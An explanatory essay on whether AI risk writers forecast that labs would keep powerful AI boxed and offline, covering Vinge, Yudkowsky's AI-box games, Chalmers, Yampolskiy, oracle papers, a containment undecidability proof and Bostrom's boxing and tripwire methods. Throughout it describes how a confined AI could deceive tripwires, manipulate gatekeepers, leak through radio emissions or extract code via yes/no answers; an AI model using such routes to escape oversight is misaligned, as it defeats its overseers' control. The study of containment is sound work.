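# Did AI risk writers expect powerful AI to be kept boxed and offline?

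## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

When people warn that artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, others sometimes reply that AI risk writers wrongly predicted that laboratories would never connect powerful AI to the internet. The reply is aimed at authors such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose books on the dangers of very capable machines came out in the decade before ChatGPT. They wrote a good deal about whether anyone could keep a dangerous AI in a sealed environment and what would happen if it got out. If they also expected laboratories to confine their AI, they misjudged the laboratories badly, and a reader may fairly wonder what else they misjudged.

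The retort became easy to make on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI's launch post *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced add-ons that let ChatGPT read live web pages, run code and use other firms' services. Before plugins, ChatGPT had no information about events after about September 2021, The Star's *ChatGPT connected to internet by parent company OpenAI* (2023) reported the next day. A language model, the kind of program underneath ChatGPT, can by itself only produce text, and if the text contains instructions, something else has to carry them out. Plugins did this, so a user could have the chatbot look up the day's news, book a flight or order food. OpenAI compared them to "eyes and ears" for the model.

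OpenAI warned of "significant new risks" and reported that its testers had found ways that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. The company gave access to a small group of users first. It also credited earlier language models that read from the web, including its own WebGPT, though these were less well known than ChatGPT.

### Boxes, sandboxes and being offline

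The arguments in the books are mostly about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Tegmark (2023) defines it more briefly as "general intelligence far beyond human level" in his TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Boxing such a system means confining it so it can affect the outside world only through a few approved channels. In the usual picture, the AI runs on a sealed computer and exchanges messages with one person, the gatekeeper, who decides what to do with its answers and could let it out.

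Keeping an AI offline is only one part of boxing it. An AI that can freely control a factory's robots is not boxed, even if it has no internet connection. An AI that can only fetch web pages has little freedom, although it is online. OpenAI's browsing plugin was close to this in March 2023. It could make only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages, and it could not submit forms. OpenAI claimed only that this reduced certain risks.

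A sandbox is a restricted computing environment in which developers train or test a system, or run the code it writes. OpenAI used one in its plugin launch, the event that supposedly ended the idea of boxing. The launch gave ChatGPT a web browser, but it also included a code interpreter that ran the model's programs behind a firewall with no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that this made the tool less useful and thought it "the right initial tradeoff". The sandbox contained only the code, and the public could still talk to the model itself.

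### Who has said it

The strong form of the retort is that AI risk writers predicted laboratories would keep powerful AI offline. It is difficult to find a named author who has published this claim, and it would be unfair to attribute it to someone who said something milder. The statements that named people have made since 2023 are milder, and some contradict the strong claim.

Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* is a fair example of how outsiders remember the warnings. He writes that an AI trying to escape its sandbox is "exactly what doomers predicted". This credits AI risk writers with a prediction about the AI's behavior, not its developers'. But a story about escape requires a box, so a listener could understandably conclude that the writers also predicted developers would keep AI in one.

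People inside the field tell the story the other way round. They say there was once an argument about boxing AI, and then companies simply connected their systems to the internet. The fullest version is *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares. They answer the title question with "They won't." As they recall it, some fifteen years earlier sceptics held that "nobody would be dumb enough" to give an AI much freedom of action. The sceptics expected anyone building an advanced machine to lock it in a physical and digital box with suitably paranoid gatekeepers, so they saw little to worry about. Now that companies compete to give their systems access to the web and people's email, Yudkowsky and Soares find the idea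 that a laboratory might even try boxing "rather quaint".

Their old reply to the sceptics, which was not a forecast either, was that a completely sealed machine would be safe but useless. Builders could easily seal one off by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. But they want cures and inventions from a superintelligence, so some channel has to stay open. Suppose the only channel is one person, Alice. To turn the AI's answers into new technology, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will then be able to act in the world through her. It need not trick her for this to work, though Yudkowsky thinks it could, and he once won a small bet by persuading a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out in a role-play.

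Boxing an AI more tightly makes it less useful, and whatever makes it useful also gives it a way to act. Someone could accept this argument without having a settled view on what laboratories will do, although it gives some reason to expect that they will leave some channel open.

This recollection is weak evidence of what sceptics said. Yudkowsky and Soares are parties to the quarrel, they are writing long after it, and they do not name a single sceptic who said such a thing. Big Think quotes Yudkowsky telling the same story in a piece about his conversation with the podcaster Ezra Klein: "Back in the day, people would always say" that a superintelligence would sit inside "a box that's not connected to the internet". This adds little because it comes from the same witness. Only texts from the period can show whether the sceptics talked like this.

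Some people in the field also make a more self-critical version of the claim. They say AI risk writers argued so persuasively that boxes would fail that nobody pressed the companies to build any, so the writers have little standing to complain about the result. This is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's recollection that researchers had been warning against internet access for years.

### Tegmark in April 2023

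Tegmark's statements matter more here than most people's because he wrote one of the books, and because a hasty reader could mistake what he said that spring for an admission that the prediction had failed.

Max Tegmark discussed the dangers of connecting AI to the internet on Fridman's podcast on 13 April (Fridman 2023, *Max Tegmark*, episode 371). In a segment titled *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he lists things that he says safety researchers had for many years called the most dangerous one could do with an AI, adding "oops" after each. The first is teaching it to write code, as a step towards a system that improves itself. The second is connecting it to the internet, where it can download things on its own and talk to people. The last, a warning he credits to Russell, is letting it learn about human psychology and how to manipulate us.

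Twelve days later, Tegmark published a written version in TIME. He wrote that a "Don't-do-list" summing up the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding runaway growth in machine intelligence might begin with four entries: don't teach powerful AI to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public API (an interface that lets outside programmers build it into their own software), and don't start an arms race. He argued for keeping it off the internet so that it would learn only the minimum it needs to help us, and not how to manipulate us or gain power.

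This is advice, not a forecast. The entries are instructions with reasons, and he says the industry has shown it cannot regulate itself "by violating all of these rules", wording that would not make sense for forecasts. Others also took it as advice. Futurism summed up his point about coding, the internet and the public API as things "we shouldn't have" done, and *Summary*, a digest of the podcast on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists internet access among the breaches of "reasonable safety norms".

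Shortly before the "oops" passage in the Fridman interview, Tegmark admits that some expectations had failed. He says that capabilities had advanced faster than many people thought they would and that policy had moved more slowly. He adds that much technical safety research had counted on large language models and other poorly understood systems not reaching human-level AI. He is willing to admit that his side guessed wrong, but he does not name internet access among the wrong guesses.

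The list is Tegmark's own summary, and he cites no text that contains it. It shows what one prominent author remembered in 2023, but none of this establishes how many writers had given the advice.

The forecast does appear in the same conversation, but it is attributed to other people. Tegmark retells a recent tweet by Yudkowsky that made him laugh. It said that people used to make fun of Yudkowsky for worrying, because developers who got to really strong AI would obviously never connect it to the internet and would keep it in a box to study it. Now, the tweet continued, the attitude was more or less "let's make a chatbot". The supplement tells the same story two years later. But Tegmark is loosely paraphrasing a joke aloud, and the source is again Yudkowsky, so the retelling hardly counts as independent confirmation.

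### Forecast, advice, assumption

A passage about boxing may be a forecast that laboratories will box their systems, advice that they should, or an assumption, for the sake of argument, that they did. Yudkowsky recalls sceptics forecasting that developers would put the AI in a box with no internet connection. Tegmark gives advice when he writes, "Don't connect it to the internet". Yudkowsky and Soares make an assumption when they begin their story about Alice with "Suppose that the AI is only allowed to talk to one person". The retort, read literally, is about forecasts.

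Supporting the claim would take a passage, written before the companies connected their systems, in which the writer states that developers will, or probably will, keep such an AI off the internet. This has to be the writer's own view, not one reported in order to attack it. The passage also has to concern the right kind of AI. ChatGPT in 2023 was not a superintelligence, and Tegmark told Fridman that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was "a baby technology". Connecting a chatbot to the internet does not strictly refute someone who expected laboratories to lock up a superintelligence, though it makes that expectation much less plausible. Duration matters too, because the word "never" is in the retort, and expecting developers to box a system while they study it is much weaker than expecting them never to connect it.

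A writer can expect AI to be kept boxed without saying so. If a writer's whole safety plan depends on tests inside a box, and the writer never considers that a laboratory might skip the box, it would be fair to infer that the writer expected laboratories to use one. But a single quoted sentence isn't enough to support that inference, which requires reading the whole book.

Advice alone cannot make the retort true, because people often advise against things they expect others to do. Someone who puts up a "no diving" sign beside a pool is not predicting that nobody will dive. The retort needs a second passage in which the writer expects laboratories to follow the advice, perhaps because it is in their own interest or because no competent engineer would do otherwise. Without such a passage, the worst one can say is that the writers gave advice that the companies did not take. That might be a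 reason to criticize how they gave the advice or how realistic it was, but it does not show that they made a wrong forecast.

Assumptions are the hardest to recognise, because in a story a sentence such as "the team keeps the machine unplugged" reads like plain description. Writers often assume a box to give the other side its best case, then argue that the AI would still get out, or get what it wants through Alice. That argument also holds without the box, since an AI that is dangerous inside one is no safer outside it. Signs of an assumption include words like "suppose" and "even if", and an opponent's proposal just before the passage.

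An assumption would support the retort in either of two cases. The first is that the writer says elsewhere that the careful team in the story is a realistic picture of how laboratories will behave, which makes the assumption a forecast. The second is that the argument works only if there is a box. For example, a writer might argue that the world will get a warning because the first dangerous system will misbehave while still confined. If nobody confines the system, that warning won't come, so the writer is relying on laboratories to confine it, even if the writer never says so.

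Writers also switch between these uses within a page. Yudkowsky and Soares do it in two short lines. "They won't" is worded as a forecast, though the outcome was already visible by 2025, and "It wouldn't work if they did" assumes a box in order to argue that it would fail. Quoting either line alone would give a one-sided view of their position. The same is true of older texts, so it helps to ask who is speaking, whom they are answering, and what the argument would lose without the box.

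## Who first proposed keeping an AI in a box, and who objected?

In 1986 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, suggested that people could confine machines more intelligent than themselves and study what the machines produced. Later supporters and critics of the proposal both credit him with it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, reports in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Drexler expected superhuman machines soon and thought them a threat, but believed that rules or physical confinement would let people use their results safely. Vinge disagrees, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine living under house arrest, with only a narrow data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. A minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge has little doubt that,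 over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point with their story about Alice.

That prisoner is only a human who thinks fast. Vinge thought a mind that was better than ours, not just faster, would differ from us profoundly, so the example understates the difficulty of confining one.

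Vinge also considered building the rules into the machine's own mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. This forecast conflicts with the one the retort attributes to AI risk writers. It concerns rules inside the machine rather than confinement, but Vinge made a similar argument about restrictions in general. Every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage, he wrote, that forbidding it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that large computer networks might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, in which case nobody would have had a chance to keep it offline.

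### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the argument over boxes into a bet. His web page about it opens with an exchange between two unnamed people. The first asks why we don't just keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until we are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one would persuade someone to let it out. The first can't imagine any argument that would persuade him. The second offers to play the AI in a private chat and to pay him $10 if he doesn't let it out.

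This exchange is better evidence about the sceptics than what Yudkowsky recalled in the 2020s, because he wrote it at the time. It is still his version of them, since he wrote both parts. But he adds that he will play only against people who are "actually advocating" a box for transhuman AI, which suggests that he had met some. The sceptic in the exchange proposes a box without saying what laboratories will do. Still, anyone reassured by a box is counting on somebody to use one. If that amounts to a forecast, it was made by the people Yudkowsky was arguing against.

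Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. The players agreed in advance only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to try again.

Under these rules, the person playing the AI may use any argument, including dishonest ones, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including arguing illogically, refusing to be persuaded and dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking until the time is up. The AI's player decides the result of any test of the AI, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say that the AI has supplied one.

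To win, the person playing the AI must get the gatekeeper to release the AI voluntarily. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does getting him to grant the AI an internet connection that can only send GET requests. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought a real transhuman AI could obviously use such a connection to escape. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's browsing plugin in much the same way as a precaution, though for a far weaker AI than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

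By his own account, Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. He later played three more, after people began offering thousands of dollars in stakes, and won the first but lost the other two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. His reason for the secrecy is that people who read a transcript would say that they, unlike the gatekeeper, would have held out, whereas someone who doesn't know what happened can't be so sure. Secrecy makes sense as a way to win an argument, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the gatekeepers gave way to something that would work on a guard in a real laboratory, or only in a game between people interested in AI risk.

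Five games are also too few to establish a success rate. If Yudkowsky had the same chance of winning each game, three wins in five would be consistent with any chance from about 15% to about 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The players were also self-selected. He won only one of the three games with large stakes, perhaps because gatekeepers resist harder when more depends on it, or perhaps by luck. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

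Still, the games do count against the sceptic's claim that nobody could persuade him, which he based on being unable to imagine it. If a gatekeeper began just as confident and then let a human player out, his confidence was a poor guide to what he would do. One honest win is enough to show this, but it doesn't tell us how often a boxed AI would succeed against a laboratory that had prepared for it.

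Other people have played since, with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, reports two wins, but was dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's rules and wrote a set of changes. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that the AI player lost and the gatekeeper found uninteresting. One reader responded that he would tell a real AI that its argument sounded plausible, think about it overnight and ask some other smart people. Yudkowsky's rules leave little room for this. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips straight to the end of the week, and he may not consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have the time to run it. The original game therefore tests a rather weak box, since a laboratory that took boxing seriously would surely want more than one person to approve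 a release.

### A box for the early stages

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a box and explained why it would eventually fail. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that autumn, describes the proposal. Chalmers thought the most likely route to very capable AI was simulated evolution inside a virtual world that humans create and monitor. He thought this was also the safest route, provided the world contained "no red pills", a reference to the pill that lets a person leave the simulation in the film *The Matrix*.

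In his 2010 paper, Chalmers concedes that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless. A completely sealed AI would be useless, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, and as soon as we look into its world, some information comes out. Its makers will also have some way to give it more access to our world, and an AI that understands human psychology can work out how to get them to do so. They would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well, by not talking to the AI, not letting it read human texts, and removing any hint that someone had designed its world. Chalmers concludes that even then, a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

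He still recommends virtual worlds for the first systems, because they should give us at least an initial period to observe an AI without giving it control over anything of ours. If the AI turns out well, we can then remove some of the barriers, first by allowing limited communication and later by giving it bodies in our world and access to its own code. He says its makers could connect it to the internet, among other things, and that many of the benefits may come from this kind of access.

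Chalmers advised boxing an AI for a while. He expected people to want the connection eventually, which is hard to square with the "never" in the retort. Developers have not followed his advice even in the early stages, since language models learn from huge amounts of human text. Some readers expected as much. One online commenter replied to Chalmers that there would be test harnesses, but of course we wouldn't keep such machines restrained permanently, because then we couldn't use them.

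Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up the problem after Chalmers. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) treats it as a computer security problem of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot pass information out, openly or covertly, without permission. He reviews earlier answers and their shortcomings, then proposes a protocol for a more secure environment. He claims only that it "might delay" the harm while people benefit from the machine. He suggests that letting the AI answer only yes or no would make persuasion harder. He considered Yudkowsky's games unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible.

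Yampolskiy also wrote that an AI should "never be let out" of the box "regardless of circumstances", a line that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) quote in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. This was a recommendation, though someone could easily misremember it as a prediction that AI would be kept boxed. He did not expect the box to hold forever, even if people followed his advice. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement "unlikely".

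That seems to have become the common view among people who worry about AI. The wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom, Multicore and others, says that long-term boxing of an artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human abilities across most fields, is "not regarded as likely" to work. This judgement is about whether boxing would work, so it leaves open whether laboratories will try it.

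### Machines that only answer questions

The most careful study of boxing from these years is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its subject is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought oracles worth studying because making an unrestricted AI safe had proved considerably harder than expected. An oracle looked like a smaller version of the problem, so even failing to make one safe would teach researchers something about the larger one.

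Some of the precautions they discuss are physical. The builders can isolate the hardware and leave one simple channel for the answers. They can also return the oracle to its starting state after each answer, so that it cannot get to know its questioner or carry out a plan over many conversations. Tripwires can shut it down if it does something suspicious. Other precautions concern the oracle's goals, since a machine that isn't trying to get out is much easier to confine. But giving a superintelligence safe goals is the problem the box was supposed to avoid, and if we knew how to do that, we would have less need for the box.

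They don't trust any of these measures very far. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the same institute that covers much of the same ground, makes both points more strongly. It describes oracles as "not particularly safe", because people remain open to traps and manipulation or may come to depend on the answers. But it also considers them "strictly safer than general AIs", and adds that builders can take further precautions.

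The phrase "strictly safer" is right if we compare the same AI with and without restrictions, because restrictions only take options away from it. It is less clearly right if the box changes what people are willing to build. A laboratory might run a machine as a boxed oracle when it would never have dared to run it unconfined, in which case the box has made things worse. A box also doesn't prevent people from depending on the AI. If a government does whatever the oracle recommends, the oracle has a great deal of power without escaping.

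In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom mostly assume that the AI is boxed, and ask what could go wrong if somebody built an oracle and what might help. The paper shows that they thought boxing realistic enough to study, and Bostrom included it in the classification of control methods he published two years later.

In a 2013 Aeon essay about Bostrom and his colleagues, the journalist Ross Andersen wrote that no rational human community would hand control of its civilisation to an AI. He doubted that many would build a machine that carries out wishes, either. But he thought someone might one day consider it safe to build an oracle, a machine that only answers questions through a speaker or a text channel. He then discussed the dangers of oracles.

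This is evidence for the retort. Andersen says in his own voice what people would and wouldn't do, and he imagines them building a confined oracle. Someone who learned about AI risk from his essay could reasonably remember that sensible people would keep the AI in a box, and that the worry was that it would get out.

But this is limited evidence. The sentence was written by Andersen, a journalist, who does not attribute it to Bostrom. Handing over a civilisation is also a much bigger step than connecting a program to the web, and a community could refuse to do the first while doing the second every day. Finally, the sentence is about a rational community, and many of the people Andersen was writing about would have replied that they were worried because they did not expect the world to act rationally.

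### What a proof about containment can settle

Yudkowsky's games and Vinge's prisoner make it plausible that a box would fail, but they don't prove it. Alfonseca and five other computer scientists tried to prove it in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, using a famous result about what computers cannot do.

In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Mathematicians call this question the halting problem and describe it as undecidable.

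Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. Suppose we have such a test, called Harm. We give it a program and an input, and it always tells us correctly whether running that program would hurt people. Now take any program T, with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm, which does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. If that ever finishes, it does something that harms people.

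HaltHarm hurts people if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the second step and hurts nobody. So we don't need to run it. We only need to ask Harm about it:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I.

This would work for every T and every I, so Harm would give us the general procedure that Turing showed cannot exist. So there is no perfect test for harm. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a perfect test for harm. Since they assume a superintelligence could run any program, they conclude that containing one is, in general, impossible to compute.

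The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. "Undecidable" means that no single method gets every case right, but we may still be able to solve particular cases. For example, we can easily prove that a program which only prints one word will stop. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a harder example, the busy beaver problem, which is the problem of finding which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it halts. When they wrote, everyone believed that about forty remaining programs with five internal states would run forever, but nobody had proved it. Although the problem has no general solution, an online group of mathematicians and programmers settled the five-state case in 2024.

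The definition of containment also requires much more than a box, because a guard must stop every harmful action and permit every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a guard who refuses whenever he is unsure. He will block some harmless actions, but he need never let through a harmful one. A machine with no way to affect the outside world is simpler still, because it cannot carry out the harmful step whatever it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this in their proof, where they say that running T by itself harms nobody because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in such proofs, "is isolated from the external world". They object to total isolation for the familiar reason that we would lose the benefits of the AI.

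The result also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove in general that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and we use phones anyway. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. Engineers can prove that some restricted programs are safe, such as those for scheduling trains, but a machine that takes in the state of the world in order to stop epidemics or end poverty would not fit within such restrictions. They think any check on it would, at best, have a small chance of error. That is a good reason to worry about letting such a machine act, but it comes from how complicated the machine and its task would be, and it would be nearly as strong without Turing's theorem.

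## What did Bostrom's Superintelligence say about boxes and tripwires?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) devoted most of chapter 9 (pages 127 to 144 of the first edition) to ways of controlling a machine far more intelligent than its makers, including boxing. If he expected laboratories to keep such a machine offline, this chapter was a natural place to say so.

Bostrom sorts the methods into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals (p. 129). The makers have to put either kind in place before the machine becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be able to stop them. He has already rejected the easier plan of watching the machine in a sandbox and releasing it if it behaves well, because a machine with bad goals would also behave well in order to be released. Watching still has some use, because bad behaviour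 during development shows that something has gone wrong, as he points out in a note (p. 283).

### Sealing the machine

In physical containment, the makers give the system no robotic arms, inside or outside the box, and they enclose the hardware in a metal mesh that blocks radio signals (p. 129). The mesh matters because even a computer with no transmitter gives off radio waves from the currents in its circuits, and an AI might learn to shape those waves by choosing what to compute. Bostrom mentions a 1975 program for the Altair 8800, an early microcomputer, that played music through a transistor radio held close to the machine (p. 283).

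A mesh stops that leak, but Bostrom wonders how many others nobody has thought of. He tentatively suggests that someone who has been certain N times that a system was safe, and was wrong every time, should next time put the chance that it is safe at no more than 1/(N + 1) (p. 283). After four such mistakes, the limit is 20%.

Bostrom thinks physical containment is easy to do, works with many designs, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But it makes the machine less useful and may give people a false sense of security. To address the second problem, he suggests treating confinement as "icing on the cake" and putting the main effort elsewhere (p. 130). This is lukewarm advice to use a box without relying on it for safety.

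Informational containment restricts what the AI can communicate to the outside, including over the internet. A superintelligence that can send messages can get people to do things for it, even if it has no machinery of its own. So Bostrom calls barring it from communications networks "an obvious informational containment method" (p. 130). He means that the method is an obvious one to consider. He doesn't predict that laboratories will use it, and in the next paragraph he explains why it isn't enough.

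Bostrom writes that keeping the AI offline does not ensure safety while people still talk to it (p. 130). During development these people are the programmers, and later they might include the owner. If the AI can persuade or trick one of them into giving it an internet connection, the box fails. In a note, Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's games and infers that a superintelligence can do what a human can (p. 283). He allows that real gatekeepers might resist harder.

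The makers can also restrict how the AI communicates. They might allow it to send only text, so that it can't play on the gatekeeper's emotions with sounds and images. Bostrom expects this to help little, since books have a great effect on people and are not even interactive (p. 283). The makers might instead allow only yes-or-no answers, as Yampolskiy also suggested.

Even that doesn't limit what the oracle can eventually output. The gatekeeper could ask such an oracle to think of a more powerful AI, and then ask whether the first symbol of its code is a zero, then the second, and so on (p. 285). A program a million bits long would take a million questions, after which the gatekeeper could run it outside the box. This could happen without the oracle tricking anyone, as long as someone wanted the program enough to keep asking.

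Bostrom agrees with Chalmers that an AI in complete isolation, the most extreme form of boxing, would be "rather useless" (p. 131). Studying it would end the isolation, as Chalmers also saw, because anything scientists can observe is a channel out of the box, including the machine's power use and the traces it leaves after they switch it off. An AI that expected observers could arrange these things to influence them. For example, it might break down in whatever way would make the engineers most likely to restart it.

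A boxed AI can still be useful without a network connection, as long as it isn't completely isolated. In chapter 10, Bostrom describes how people could use an oracle they don't trust (p. 147). They could ask it for the proof of a mathematical theorem, which may take a genius to find but which a simple program can check. Where checking takes a lot of work, they could check a random sample. If 5% of the oracle's answers were false, for example, a random check of 60 answers would catch at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Sampling doesn't help with answers that nobody can check, because a deceitful oracle could tell the truth whenever checking was possible and lie about the rest. A tight box therefore makes an AI only slightly less useful in mathematics, but much less useful in fields where people have to act on an answer before they can tell whether it was right.

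### Rewards and slow computers

Incentive methods give the AI reasons to behave well whatever its goals are (pp. 131–135). In one version, the AI is a member of society and obeys the law because others would penalise it if it didn't. Bostrom objects that this needs a balance of power, since nobody can fine or imprison an agent that is stronger than everyone else together. He lists this method as a form of capability control alongside boxing, but it doesn't use a box, because the AI has to be out in the world before society can restrain it.

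In the other version, the makers reward the AI for cooperating. Bostrom imagines an AI built to want tokens made of secret number sequences. The first token gives it 99% of the highest score it could ever get, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, rebelling carries at least a 2% risk, and losing a token ends the supply. If the score the AI can still gain is 1, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the next token alone, while rebelling is worth at most 0.98. The AI should therefore cooperate, though the margin is tiny.

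The scheme fails if the AI doubts that people will keep rewarding it, or if people can't tell whether its work is any good. Bostrom adds that an AI "not boxed to begin with" might simply take the tokens (p. 133), so he evidently did not assume that every AI would start in a box.

He also discusses "anthropic capture," in which an AI might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation and cooperate in case whoever runs the simulation rewards it for doing so. He calls this esoteric but very important (pp. 134–135, 143).

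Stunting limits the AI's intellect or its information. Its makers could run it on slow hardware, give it little memory, or restrict what goes into the box as well as what comes out (p. 135). An AI stunted too little may work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software" (p. 136). Bostrom grants that a severely stunted AI is safe, but it wouldn't protect anyone for long, because some other system would start improving itself instead, perhaps slightly later. This objection would make little sense if he expected every laboratory to restrain its AI.

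*Superintelligence 13*, a post from a 2014 online reading group on the book, extends the objection to boxes and tripwires, arguing that they seem only to stall a superintelligence and that an unrestrained AI will overtake the restrained one as soon as someone is less careful. It then suggests that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

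Keeping an AI offline can also stunt it by limiting what it can learn. Tegmark advised it for that reason in 2023. Bostrom doubts that this would hold back a superintelligence. Suppose its makers give it only facts about peptide chemistry. From what the data include and leave out, it might work out what instruments chemists have, how those instruments are made, and something about the society that made them. It might learn a good deal just by examining its own code. He thinks it would be imprudent to make withholding information "the main check" on its power (p. 136). He is more hopeful about limiting hardware during development, which would let the makers test the AI at several levels of ability before it reached the highest.

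One member of the reading group proposed going further and never letting the AI see program code. Another replied that this might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. This is the same dilemma, since removing the dangerous knowledge may also remove the intelligence people wanted.

### Tripwires and the fake network port

A tripwire runs tests on the AI, perhaps without its knowledge, and shuts it down if it finds signs of dangerous activity (p. 137). The programmers can then study recordings of its activity and make changes before restarting it, or abandon the project if the fault is fundamental. Bostrom recommends a "flight recorder" that stores everything the AI does, including the timing of the programmers' keystrokes, in a form that nobody can overwrite (p. 284).

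He distinguishes tripwires by what they monitor:

- **Behaviour.** Detectors around the box pick up attempts to break out, such as radio signals or the use of computing resources that are off limits.
- **Ability.** Frequent automatic tests measure the AI's skills. If it improves unexpectedly fast or gets close to a dangerous level, the makers slow it down or pause it.
- **Content.** The makers monitor what happens inside the AI. They look for changes to its final goals and, if possible, for the moment when it first forms the intention to deceive them.

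The last kind may not work with every design. Bostrom notes that some neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal connections, store information in ways that need not match human concepts. He says this may be a reason to avoid them (p. 137). Developers have not avoided them, and the language models behind ChatGPT are neural networks. But Bostrom was giving a possible reason to avoid neural networks, not predicting that developers would. His remark about barring an AI from computer networks is likewise not a prediction that developers would do so.

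Bostrom's example of a tripwire involves internet access. Suppose the makers have designed an AI that should not want to go online. They install what looks like an Ethernet port but connect it to a switch that shuts the machine down (p. 138). The AI should leave the port alone if the design works, so an attempt to use it reveals a fault without giving the AI a real connection.

The test is informative only if the AI tries to use the port. An AI that leaves it alone may be well designed, or it may be clever enough to suspect a trap. This is less of a problem early in development, when the AI may not yet be that clever.

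The fake port is also useless if the AI has a real one. If its makers have given it a web browser, going online is normal behaviour and they learn nothing from it. So this tripwire depends on isolation, and that assumption could support the retort. But Bostrom introduces the tripwire as an example, with an "if", and his case doesn't depend on it. Makers can test a connected AI's abilities or look inside it just as they can with an isolated one. They can be somewhat less confident that switching it off will be enough, since a connected AI may already have copied itself elsewhere.

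Bostrom considers tripwires an important additional safeguard during development. He advises designers to write down how they expect the system to work and set a tripwire for each expectation, with the condition that managers must take the alarms seriously. He is much less confident about tripwires for a full superintelligence. Their power to restrain it "must remain very much in doubt", because it would be hard to be sure that it couldn't get around any tripwire people had devised (p. 138).

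### Why he put more weight on goals

Boxes, stunting and tripwires all set the makers against the machine, and they work only until it can outwit its makers. Motivation selection, which means shaping what the machine wants, would remove the conflict. A superintelligence is good at getting what it wants, so if it really wants to avoid harming people, its intelligence makes them safer (p. 138). Its makers would also have less reason to isolate it, so they would not have to give up most of its usefulness.

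Bostrom gives his general verdict on capability control at the start of chapter 12, calling it "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" (p. 185). He adds that, unless the plan is to keep superintelligence "bottled up forever", somebody will have to learn how to give it the right goals. He mentions permanent confinement as a plan someone might have, and then spends the chapter on what to do otherwise. According to the retort, permanent confinement is what writers like him expected.

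Bostrom is not optimistic about giving an AI good goals. He considers four ways to do it and finds difficulties with all of them (pp. 138–143). The makers could write the goals or rules directly into the code, but he thinks the obstacles to this may be impossible to overcome. Even the rule that a robot must not harm a human being, or let one come to harm, leaves unclear how the robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. The makers could also give the AI deliberately modest goals, which he calls domesticity. They could tell it to work out what we would want after long and careful thought, and then to do that. Or they could start with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent.

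A critic could fairly say that Bostrom prefers methods nobody knows how to carry out to one that needs little more than a locked room and a metal cage. He would have to reply that the cage is easy only because it postpones the harder problem of getting the AI's goals right. A box can hold the AI while it is weaker than its makers, which gives them time to work on that problem, but they will need to have solved it by the time the AI is stronger than they are.

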